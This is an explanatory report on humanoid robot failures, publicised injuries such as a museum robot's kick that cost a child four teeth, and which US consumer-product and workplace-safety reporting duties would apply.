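# Mandatory malfunction reporting for humanoid robots in China, the European Union and the United States

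## What is a humanoid robot malfunction, and who could report it?

A humanoid robot has a torso, arms and usually legs, and is built to work in spaces and with tools made for people. Most are meant for general use rather than one fixed task, so what they do depends on their software and their user. Companies now sell and rent them to factories, shops, museums and households. If one falls on a customer or sets fire to a storeroom, someone may be legally required to report it to a public authority. Who must report, and how soon, depends on the country, where the robot was working and what went wrong.

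"Humanoid" is hard to define. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes how a study group at IEEE, the engineers' professional body, considered whether a humanoid needs two legs or a head, and then declined to define the word. Every strict definition excluded robots that belonged in the category, while a loose one covered any robot with a human-like feature. The group recommended classifying all robots by structure, behaviour and use. A reporting law that applied to "humanoids" by name would face the same problem of definition, since a torso on wheels can do much of the work of a torso on legs.

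### How many there are

The market-research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier and about 78% of them in China, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Other counts for the same six months differ considerably. Counterpoint Research counted a little over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors.

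The Chinese government's figures are for production. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (高, 2026) reports that an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave that forecast on 19 October 2026. By the end of June, Chinese companies had developed more than 400 models and built over 40,000 units. Some of the gap between that number and IDC's may be robots that have been built but not yet delivered. Production is growing steeply. In all of 2025, China made 12,800 humanoids, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China.

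Market research firms agree less on where the robots go. IDC attributed 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to research and education, stage and display work, and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8% in 2025. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firms probably define their categories differently (a paid dance show could count as "commercial"). The split matters for reporting because a factory owner and a parent have different duties. IDC also recorded the first real shipments to households, which were of small, cheap models that makers sell online for children's education and companionship.

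### How a humanoid differs from a caged arm

A conventional industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor behind a fence. If someone opens the gate, the control system stops the arm, and it stays in place when the power is off.

An emergency stop that makes a robot arm safe can make a humanoid on legs fall, because the humanoid has no stable resting state without power. Prather and Keller explain why with the support polygon, the area that a robot's contact points mark out on the ground. A robot whose centre of mass stays above that area can stand with its power off. A walking humanoid keeps moving its weight outside the polygon and catching itself, so it stays up only while its motors and software keep working. The international standards body ISO calls this "actively controlled stability" in a draft safety standard, and notes that such a robot could become unstable without power.

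A humanoid can do harm when it falls. The models in the study group's data average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, and nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. These averages are over models, not robots sold, and the small household machines are presumably lighter. Prather and Keller warn that a failed robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person under it. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazard, but a humanoid in mid-stride may have to take another step or swing an arm to reach a stable posture, and that movement can hit someone.

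Humanoids are also meant to work outside safety cages. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected this to happen within 18 months, with safety standards far from ready. The ISO draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover a robot that guides museum visitors. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as one that a remote worker steers around a warehouse. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that balance recovery and falls fit neither the rules for robot cells nor those for driverless trucks.

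Two further differences make a failure hard to reconstruct. The maker can update the software remotely, so a robot may behave differently the day after it passed its checks, even though its serial number and parts are unchanged. The robot may also be under teleoperation, meaning that a person at a distance controls all or part of the task. A bystander who is hit cannot tell whether software or a person was controlling the robot. MERICS observes that humanoids in impressive demonstrations seldom act autonomously and instead follow a prepared programme or a human operator.

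### How humanoids fail

Loss of balance is the failure most specific to legged robots. A warehouse robot carrying a crate might slip on a patch of oil and fall because it takes a corrective step too late, even if every motor and sensor worked. Engineers usually express the reliability of a safety function as a probability of dangerous failure per hour. This measure works for a brake or a relay, but Prather and Keller argue that it is a poor fit for falls, because a fall depends on what the robot is doing and on what surface, and the risk can arise without any component failing. A reporting rule that covered only broken parts would therefore miss many falls.

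A perception error can lead a robot to act dangerously. If the vision software labels a toddler's arm behind a sofa as a cushion, the planning software could route the robot's hand straight through it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how one misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan, then a dangerous action. Homes make perception difficult. Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects as the difficulties.

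A robot can also move unsafely when it perceives its surroundings correctly, if it has a learned controller, which is a neural network, often trained in simulation, that turns sensor readings into joint commands. If the robot's foot catches in a cable, the readings may be unlike any in the network's training, and the network may output commands for a series of violent kicks. No engineer wrote an instruction to kick, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

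Some commands cannot be interrupted. For example, suppose a child climbs onto the stage while a robot is dancing. The attendant presses "stop" in the phone app, but the app holds the command until the routine has finished. A button that cut the power would work immediately, but the robot might fall on the child.

A battery can catch fire hours after it is damaged. For example, museum staff might plug in a robot that fell that afternoon and go home, and a dented cell could ignite overnight. The battery can still be a hazard after the robot is retired. *退役”潮临近，人形机器人该怎样妥善“安置* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, reports that when the American maker Figure AI wanted to melt down its retired Figure 02 robots, some foundries refused to let machines with lithium-ion batteries into their equipment.

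A lost connection matters most when a robot is teleoperated. Suppose a remote worker is guiding a home robot that is carrying a pan of hot soup, and the video freezes. The robot has to keep its balance and hold the pan level until the connection returns. A robot with poor fallback software might keep following its last command and walk into the table.

An attacker could deliberately cause several of these failures, for instance by using a stolen maintenance password to walk a shop's robot into a queue of customers. A less visible method is to feed the robot false signals, so that intact software acts on a scene that does not exist. Li and colleagues cover this under sensor attacks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

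Finally, in cases of operator error, the robot works as specified but someone uses it incorrectly. For example, a rental attendant starts a kickboxing routine while spectators are standing well inside the clearance specified in the manual, and the robot breaks someone's wrist.

### Malfunction, incident, near miss and defect

Individual laws word these terms in their own ways, but the distinctions are:

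- A malfunction is a failure of the robot to perform as specified or reasonably expected, whether or not it hurts anyone.
- An incident is an event in which a robot caused or contributed to injury or damage, whether by malfunction, misuse or operator error.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused injury but did not.
- A defect is a fault in design, manufacture or warnings that makes a whole model or batch unreasonably dangerous.

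A humanoid robot that greets shoppers might fail to detect a low glass table the morning after its maker installs a vision update, then trip and land where a shopper stood a second earlier. The fall would be a malfunction and a near miss, but not an incident, because it caused no injury or damage. If the fall had broken the shopper's foot, the same malfunction would have caused an incident. If an attendant with a clear view had steered the robot into the table by remote control, the broken foot would be an incident without a malfunction.

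Nobody in the shop can tell whether there is a defect, because that depends on whether the update makes every robot of the model miss glass tables. The maker's engineers could discover this on a test bench before any robot had fallen, in which case there would be a defect but no event to report.

The phrase "reasonably expected" will cause arguments. A fixed arm's specification gives its path, speed and load, but the maker of a general-purpose robot may have specified nothing about folding laundry with a cat in the room. If the robot steps on the cat, the maker can reply that the software performed within its known limits, while the owner will feel that a household robot should not do that. If the maker alone classifies the event, the maker's narrower reading will tend to prevail.

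### Who knows about a failure

Knowledge of a failure is scattered among companies and people who may never speak to each other.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design files, test results, complaints, data from connected robots | The scene, the medical outcome, robots that are offline |
| Importer | Sales records, complaints, returned units | Source code and detailed logs |
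| Integrator (the firm that fits the robot to a site) | Site layout, task settings, added tools | Events at other customers' sites |
| Software supplier | Versions, known bugs, crash data from its own component | The state of the hardware, what happened to people |
| Rental company | Repairs and repeat faults across its fleet | The cause inside the software |
| Employer | Witnesses, camera footage, injury and absence records | Whether other sites had the same failure |
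| Householder | What happened in the room | Logs, and often any idea whom to tell |
| Hospital | The injury, the treatment, the patient's account | Make, model and software version |
| Insurer | Claims and costs across several makers | Near misses, and anything that nobody claimed for |

In practice the roles overlap. The Chinese maker AgiBot also rents out its robots and maintains them remotely (张, *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*), so one company can hold both the design files and the service history. A firm that supplies teleoperators may have the only video of an event.

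Even the manufacturer may need other companies' help to work out why a robot failed. 科技日报 notes that a humanoid's data is spread across the motion controller, the sensors, cloud platforms and nearby computing devices, among other places. Shared components can also hide a pattern of failures. Most major Chinese makers work with products from the American chip company Nvidia in some way, according to MERICS. A bug in a common software module could cause one odd fall at each of five makers, and none would have reason to suspect that the falls were related.

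### Four kinds of report

Every duty to report starts with a particular fact, called the reporting trigger. The four main kinds of report differ mostly in their triggers.

A defect notice covers a whole model or batch. It is required when someone, normally the manufacturer or importer, learns that the product is dangerous. The notice can come before anyone is hurt and often leads to a recall, which for a robot may only mean a software correction. This kind of reporting is weak because it depends on the company reaching an unwelcome conclusion about its own product. In the shop example, the maker would have to report only once it had connected the fall with the update.

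Harm to a person, such as a death or a hospital stay, triggers an injury report. An employer can file one without knowing why the robot moved, and it can cover injuries caused by operator error as well as by malfunction. It would not cover a near miss, such as a shopper stepping out of the robot's way in time.

The third kind, a report of a single event, can cover that near miss if its trigger is broad enough, such as any fall in a public place. It records the time, the place, the software version and whether a person was in control. Ideally, it also includes data from an event recorder, a protected log of what the robot sensed and did. However, robots in research laboratories fall over routinely, so an authority that asked for a report of every fall would receive many of no interest.

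A periodic summary gives totals for a month or a quarter. Its value depends on exposure data, meaning the hours, tasks or units in use. Twelve falls amount to 6 per thousand hours if the robots walked for 2,000 hours, but only 0.06 if they walked for 200,000. Shipment figures are a poor substitute for hours because they count an unused robot at a university the same as one working two shifts a day in a warehouse. Market researchers also disagree on the shipment figures.

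## What is known about humanoid robots injuring people, and how did it come out?

Nobody knows how often humanoids hurt people, because nobody collects data on injuries or hours of use. Only a handful of cases are publicly known, mostly from performances in China. They came out through journalists, online videos and, in the United States, an employee's lawsuit. None of the known injuries was fatal.

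### The kick at the Xiangyang science museum

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten took its pupils to watch a robot perform at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives the account of the mother of a five-year-old girl, who later watched the museum's camera footage several times. At about 10:15 a.m., the children were standing around the robot when an employee steered it closer. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit the girl on the upper lip.

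She lost one front tooth immediately and a second soon afterwards. Two more milk teeth came out during treatment because the blow had damaged her gum. Doctors put three stitches in her face, and she has since had five laser sessions for the scar. They cannot yet say whether her adult teeth will come through normally.

A contractor, Anda Chuangzhan, runs the whole museum and employed the robot's operator. A museum manager told 紫牛新闻 that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and handled the robot wrongly during a training session, not a scheduled show. By the manager's account, operator error caused the kick and the robot did not malfunction.

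The mother objects that the robot was doing a spinning kick close to small children with no barrier, warning line or attendant. The family repeatedly asked for the employee's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating log and any investigation report, but nine months later they had received none of them.

Operator error is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The log might show whether the robot followed the employee's commands, but nobody has published it. When a reporter asked Anda about the cause, its representative deferred to the museum's answer. The local authorities later gave the same explanation, so every version may have come from the museum. The museum had little reason to look for a software fault once it could blame a contractor's employee.

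On the day of the injury, the family, the museum, Anda, the kindergarten and two hospitals knew about it. A month later, on 12 December, the museum announced that its humanoid exhibit was officially open, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). Meanwhile, the parties argued about money in private. The family estimated its past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan, then lowered its claim to 150,000. At talks on 8 August 2026, Anda offered 20,000 yuan on top of the medical bills, which it called humanitarian aid rather than compensation, but the family refused.

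The public learned of the kick on 23 August 2026, when 紫牛新闻 published its story. On 27 August Anda said that it had settled with the family and would not disclose the terms. On 28 August local authorities told reporters that the parents were satisfied. They said the robot had been rehearsing for an exhibit that was not yet open, but did not explain why a kindergarten class was standing around it.

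The maker's name also came out only that week. An Anda manager told 中国新闻周刊 (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应*, 2026) that the robot was made by Unitree, a large Chinese humanoid maker. Museums often buy Unitree's robots and have them developed further for shows. Asked whether it had done this, Anda said only that it provides operating services, so it is still unclear who programmed the kick. None of these reports mentions when Unitree heard about the injury or whether anyone notified a product-safety regulator.

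### Chengdu, Linyi and Urumqi

The publicity about Xiangyang led national outlets to look for similar cases. 中国新闻周刊 described injuries in Chengdu and Urumqi, and *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡淑娟, 2026) described one in Linyi. Both repeated earlier media reports, and neither cited an official finding about the cause.

| Place and month (2026) | Injury | Stated cause | Barrier or stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
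| Shopping centre, Chengdu, February | An elderly spectator fell and had soft-tissue bruising | The robot left its preset path and moved towards the crowd | No physical barrier |
| Shopping centre, Linyi, March | A robot's leg struck a boy; the reports do not say how badly | The boy crossed the warning line during a martial-arts routine | A warning line and staff, but the robot could not promptly break off its routine |
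| Amusement park, Urumqi, June | A spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach and he crouched in pain | None beyond the routine itself | No hard barrier, with many children close by |

The Linyi case is the most informative of the three. Staff had put up a warning line and told people several times to keep back, so more careful attendants might not have prevented the injury. The rental company said that once the robot had received a command, it could not interrupt the performance in time. If that is true, it probably applies to every robot running the same software. Other renters of that model would want to know, but the published account names neither the maker nor the model.

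In Chengdu, the robot left its path, which looks like a malfunction, but someone with a remote control could also have steered it there by mistake. Luo Sikai, a lawyer whom 胡淑娟 interviewed, compares these cases with car crashes, after which the police issue a document that divides the responsibility. After a robot injury, there is usually no trusted third party to do this, and the victim can only sue. Luo also says that the maker owes nothing without evidence of a defect. That evidence may well be in logs that the victim cannot get, as in Xiangyang.

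There have almost certainly been more injuries than the four publicised. A former rental worker told 胡淑娟 that colleagues' robots had knocked into children during shows, and that staff could learn to operate a common model in an hour or two. By April 2026 China had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental, according to the business database Qichacha, though many of them may rent out few humanoids or none.

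### What a viral video is worth

Some failures are known mainly because someone filmed them. A well-known 2025 video shows a Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, thrashing about while it hangs from a crane. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the crane collapsed and that the robot narrowly missed nearby technicians. The damage makes this an incident as well as a near miss. The entry gives no technical cause, and such a video can't show whether the software, a sensor or the test set-up was at fault, or whether the same thing could happen to an H1 in a customer's building.

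In a shorter clip from December 2025, a smaller Unitree robot, the G1, kicks an engineer while copying his movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects the press coverage and includes machine-written notes on each article. The notes differ on the cause. One attributes the kick to a delay in copying the movement, and another to an error in measuring distance. A third describes the robot as teleoperated, which would mean that the engineer's own leg movement caused the kick.

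Some footage is false, including a staged video of a robot attacking people that spread in July 2026. Viral clips can alert an authority to an event, but the authority would have to find the people and the robot involved before it could count the event.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The main American case involves no confirmed injury. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

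*'Skull-Cracking Force'* summarises the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep, and narrowly missed an employee. Another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. According to the complaint, employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

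Gruendel alleges that Figure had no incident-reporting system when he joined in autumn 2024, and says he raised this immediately. If he is right, Figure may have had no reliable internal record of near misses to give a regulator that asked for one.

Figure denies the allegations. It told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier. Both sides have a lot at stake, since Gruendel is seeking damages and investors had valued Figure at $39 billion two months before the suit (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). In his complaint, Gruendel accuses executives of showing investors a detailed safety plan and cutting it back after the funding round closed.

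Figure's lawyers may also quote Gruendel's LinkedIn post from June 2025, which praised the company's "safety-forward approach", although the post's specific claim was about the battery. The force measurements should be easier to check than the reasons for the dismissal, if the case gets far enough for the company to hand over its test data. There seem to be no reports of a ruling or settlement so far, so all these claims remain allegations.

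### Who keeps a list

Three public collections cover robot incidents, and all of them depend heavily on what other people have already published.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which groups news articles by event. Software writes the summaries and classifies each article as describing an "incident", in which harm occurred, or only a "hazard". The results are rough. Of the 21 articles in the G1 entry, the software labelled 16 as incidents, one as a hazard and four as background. Two articles had nearly identical headlines, but the software labelled one an incident and the other a hazard because it detected no reported injury in the second. One background article was a forecast of technology trends for 2026.

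The monitor's entries are also a poor guide to the number of people hurt. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* combines the Chengdu collision with an XPeng robot's unrelated fall on a stage in Shenzhen, for which it records no injury. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* counts crashes before a robot sports event in August 2026 as an incident because the robots broke. That is reasonable for a general database of AI harms, but anyone counting injuries has to read each entry.

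The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Members of the public submit reports, usually news articles, and editors review them and attach them to incidents. This should produce fewer odd groupings, but an event is still left out unless someone writes about it and someone else submits the report. The database probably favours events that reach the English-language press.

The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving commercial robots, has a stricter rule for evidence. It accepts a case if it is supported by one document from a regulator or court, or by news reports on two independent websites. It links to saved copies of its sources where they exist, and publishes replies from the companies it names. The rule filters out rumours, but it also excludes injuries that only one local paper covered.

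None of the three could have found the Xiangyang case in the nine months before the family's story reached the press. They have no access to private complaints, maintenance logs or settlements. They also lack exposure data, so they cannot give injury rates.

### What industrial robots left on record

Deaths involving industrial robots are better documented, partly because most of the victims were at work. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* is based on a single document from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. In March 2018 a 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and asked a colleague to restart the machines to check the repair. The employee watched two full cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third, and the robot came down on the employee's head. The OSHA document is detailed enough for an engineer at another plant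 to see what went wrong.

Earlier deaths followed a similar course. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with Robert Williams, who climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979 to fetch parts by hand. A transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him, and nobody found his body for half an hour. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada jumped over a safety fence to repair a robot and accidentally set it moving. Investigators found that his colleagues did not know how to turn it off, although opening the fence would have cut the power. In 1984, an American die-casting worker crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot caught him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

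In each of these cases a person entered the machine's space, so fences and interlocks are a sensible response, but at Xiangyang the robot walked up to the child.

American researchers can count robot-related deaths at work because the government keeps a census of fatal work injuries. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths through a keyword search of the census, most of them involving stationary robots. The census leaves out nonfatal injuries and accidents to people who are not working, so a similar census in China would have missed all four injuries at robot shows.

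## What must be reported in the United States when a robot fails at home or at work?

The United States has no reporting duty written for humanoid robots, but two general duties can apply. A company that makes or sells a dangerous consumer product must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). An employer must notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when a worker dies or suffers certain severe injuries. If a robot breaks a warehouse worker's foot, the incident may not have to be reported to either agency.

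### Dangerous consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) of defects, according to CPSC's guidance for businesses. Householders, hospitals and insurers may complain to the commission but don't have to. A firm that rents robots to households probably counts as a distributor or retailer. It is less clear whether the duty covers a company that supplies only software.

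A company must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product meets one of several conditions, according to the commission's handbook, which Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* reproduces. One condition is that the product violates a mandatory safety rule. A small humanoid sold as a toy has to meet the federal toy standard, but there seems to be no mandatory standard for full-size humanoids. For most humanoids, the duty to report therefore depends on whether there is a defect or an unreasonable risk.

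A defect is reportable if it could create a "substantial product hazard", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines as a substantial risk of injury to the public. The commission considers the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. A battery that can ignite overnight might qualify on severity alone, even if the maker had sold only a few hundred robots.

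The commission also considers warnings and foreseeable misuse, so a company can't rule out a defect just by blaming the user. After the kick at the Xiangyang museum, the manager said the operator had misjudged the distance. That explanation would not be enough under the American rules, because the commission might still find the design or the warnings defective if an operator could easily start a spinning kick beside a child.

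A company must also report an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if it has found no defect. The commission's regulations presume that an injury is serious if it involves a fracture, a cut that needs stitches or more than a day off school or work. The injury to the girl in Xiangyang would meet that test because she needed stitches.

A near miss or a fault found on a test bench can trigger the duty to report if it points to a hazard, even if nobody was hurt. However, a company does not have to report every fall, and it makes the first judgement about which ones must be reported.

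### How long a company may wait

The company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is unsure whether the information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

For example, two owners might tell a maker's support desk that their robots toppled onto thick rugs after the same software update. If the complaints already make the danger clear, the maker has a day to report it. Otherwise, it has about two weeks to investigate by reading the logs and testing the update on a thick rug. After that, the commission presumes that the maker knows whatever a diligent investigation would have shown. This could be demanding for a maker of connected robots, because the relevant data may already be on its servers.

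CPSC staff advise companies to report "when in doubt," and many reports lead to no corrective action. A company need not report if it knows that another firm has already adequately informed the commission, but confidentiality rules generally prevent the commission from confirming this. A retailer therefore has to ask the maker and should keep proof of the answer.

Federal law also bars a company that makes or sells consumer products from punishing employees who report suspected violations to a manager or the government. Robert Gruendel, a product-safety engineer who is suing Figure AI over his dismissal, could rely on this protection only if the company's robots were consumer products.

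### Penalties

A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). "Knowingly" includes what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known. These amounts took effect in January 2022. The commission must set new ones every five years, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2016). The next schedule was due on 1 December 2026, and past schedules have taken effect the following January.

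Each product involved is a separate offence under the U.S. Code, so a maker that failed to report 143 dangerous robots would reach the cap. The commission has imposed at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023 for failure to report immediately, according to *CPSC Compliance* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In 2026, the treadmill seller Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million over a fall hazard, CPSC announced.

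A penalty at the current cap of $17.15 million would ruin most robot rental firms, but it is less than 0.05% of the $39 billion at which investors valued Figure. The U.S. Senate's *CAP Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from August 2026, would raise the maximum to $250,000 per violation and abolish the cap. For a maker with 1,000 defective robots, the theoretical maximum would rise from $17.15 million to $250 million.

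### Settled lawsuits

Section 37 of the same Act separately requires manufacturers and importers to report a model after three lawsuits over it, each for a death or grievous bodily injury. All three must end within a set two-year period, in either a settlement involving the manufacturer or a judgment for the plaintiff. The manufacturer must report within 30 days of the end of the third case. Grievous injuries include amputation, disfigurement and the loss of an important bodily function.

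The two-year periods are fixed by the calendar, and the current one ends on 31 December 2026. If a maker settled two such cases in December 2026 and a third in January 2027, section 37 would not require a report, though section 15(b) still might. A claim that the maker settles before anyone sues does not count, and neither would Gruendel's lawsuit, which is about his employment.

One advantage of section 37 over section 15(b) is that nobody has to decide whether the product is defective. By law, a report is also not an admission of a defect. But the duty applies only after three lawsuits over serious injuries have ended, which takes years, and by then the maker may have stopped selling the model. Because so few humanoids are in American homes, the duty is unlikely to produce many reports soon.

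### When a humanoid is a consumer product

Sections 15(b) and 37 apply only to consumer products. The Act defines these as articles made or distributed for sale to consumers, or for their personal use or enjoyment, at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. It excludes articles not customarily sold to or used by consumers, as well as motor vehicles and medical devices, which other agencies regulate.

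A humanoid sold online to families is a consumer product. One that a household rents by the month very probably is too, because the definition does not depend on ownership. A model sold only to car plants is not, even if an engineer later buys a used one for home use.

General-purpose robots are harder to classify because a maker may sell the same model to a university, a warehouse and a hobbyist. When Congress was considering the Act in 1972, a House committee explained that a company might lose the exclusion for an industrial product if it encouraged consumers to buy or use it and so exposed a significant number of them to danger. A maker that advertises a "research" humanoid with videos of it folding laundry in a family kitchen could therefore lose the exclusion, even if the box says "for industrial use only".

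Robots in museums and shopping centres are probably the least certain case, because the customer is a business and the public only watches. The commission could argue that a dancing robot is for the "enjoyment" of consumers in recreation. The Act does cover travelling amusement rides, which people use without buying, but that clause is limited to machines that carry passengers. A maker could reply that Congress would have added show machines if it had wanted to cover them. There seems to be no decision on a humanoid, so a maker whose robot kicked a child in an American museum could argue that it did not have to report the incident.

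### Injuries at work

OSHA's reporting duty falls on the employer. The robot's maker has no duty to report an injury at a customer's site, and the employer has no duty to tell the maker. Under the agency's regulation, an employer must report:

- a worker's death within 8 hours of learning of it, if the worker died within 30 days of the accident
- a worker's admission to hospital, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours of learning of it, if it happened within 24 hours of the accident

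Only a formal admission for treatment counts as a hospital stay, so a night under observation doesn't. The cause of the injury is irrelevant.

The report covers the time, the place, the people hurt and a brief description of what happened. It does not have to name the robot's maker, model or software version. An employer could comply by describing the incident as "a machine fell on an employee", and nobody searching the reports for humanoids would find it.

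The duty also depends on who was hurt. A shop need not tell OSHA that its robot injured a customer, because the customer is not an employee. OSHA also does not apply its rules to people who hire someone to clean their home or look after their children, so a family need not report that its robot injured a nanny. About half the states run their own workplace-safety programmes, and some require more reporting, such as California, where employers must also report serious permanent disfigurement.

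### A broken foot in a warehouse

Suppose a humanoid carrying a crate slips on oil in a warehouse and lands on a worker's foot. A hospital's emergency department X-rays the foot, finds two broken bones, puts it in a cast and sends the worker home, where the worker stays for six weeks. The maker sells this model only to businesses.

The maker has no duty to report under section 15(b) because the robot is not a consumer product, and the employer has no duty to call OSHA because the hospital did not admit the worker. The same fracture in a living room would count as a serious injury under the CPSC's regulations.

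The employer will usually have to record the injury. Employers with more than 10 workers, outside some low-risk industries, must keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid or lead to time off. Since 2024, sites with at least 100 workers in certain high-risk industries, including warehousing, have also had to send OSHA details of each case once a year. Those details include the object that harmed the employee, so "humanoid robot" could appear in a federal database. The deadline is 2 March of the following year, so OSHA might not learn of a January accident until 14 months later. A warehouse with 60 workers sends only annual totals, which would include the broken foot but not its cause.

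Small changes in the facts lead to different reports:

| What changes | Maker's duty to the CPSC | Employer's duty to OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Log entry, possibly annual data |
| Surgeons admit the worker and operate that day | None | Report within 24 hours |
| The maker also sells the model to households | Report if the fall points to a defect or unreasonable risk | Log entry, possibly annual data |
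| The robot falls on its owner at home | Report if the fall points to a defect or unreasonable risk | None |
| The robot falls on a customer in a shop | Uncertain | None |

Even where a manufacturer must report a robot's fall to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), it can do so only if it learns of the fall. A warehouse that simply restarts the robot may never tell the manufacturer.

### How much employers leave out

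Employers do not file many of the reports that OSHA requires. In 2018, the Labor Department's inspector general audited the reporting of deaths and severe injuries and cited estimates that employers did not report at least half of the severe injuries. The inspector general also found that OSHA had not given its staff adequate guidance on detecting under-reporting.

In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the annual summaries and found that employers had filed none for more than half of the sites that appeared to be required to file one. Neither audit was about robots, and the second may have included some exempt sites. But if humanoid injuries follow the same pattern, a count based on OSHA reports could miss half of the injuries that employers must report, in addition to those the rules leave out.

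Employers have little incentive to report. In 2025 the maximum fine for an ordinary OSHA violation was $16,550, and a report can lead to an inspection. Employers can also expect that OSHA will seldom learn of an unreported injury unless the worker complains.

### What the two agencies have done about humanoids

A 2021 CPSC staff report on assessing the hazards of AI in consumer products created no reporting duty. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any humanoid maker has filed a report under section 15(b), because confidentiality rules generally keep the commission from publishing a list of the reports it receives.

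OSHA has traditionally had no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on each employer's duty to remove recognised hazards. Its technical guidance deals with industrial robots. The web pages that describe an OSHA "framework" for humanoids are reliable evidence of one only if they link to a document on the agency's own site.

The commission has lost much of its independence. President Trump fired its three Democratic members in May 2025, although the Act allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission was unconstitutional. An appeals court applied the same reasoning to the CPSC in September, and a judge closed the fired members' case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News'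 *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

The dismissals left the commission with two members, and when one of them left, it had no quorum. Two new members restored the quorum on 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). With three members, if one left and nobody filled the seat, the commission would lose its quorum again six months later.

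None of this changes section 15(b), and the law firm Covington expects recalls and penalties for late reports to continue. Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) is more doubtful about new rules. After the dismissals, the remaining commissioners withdrew a proposed battery-safety rule for e-bikes and e-scooters from public comment and sent it to the White House for review, which delayed it for most of a year. All five commissioners had supported the rule's substance. A reporting rule for humanoids would presumably need White House support from the start.

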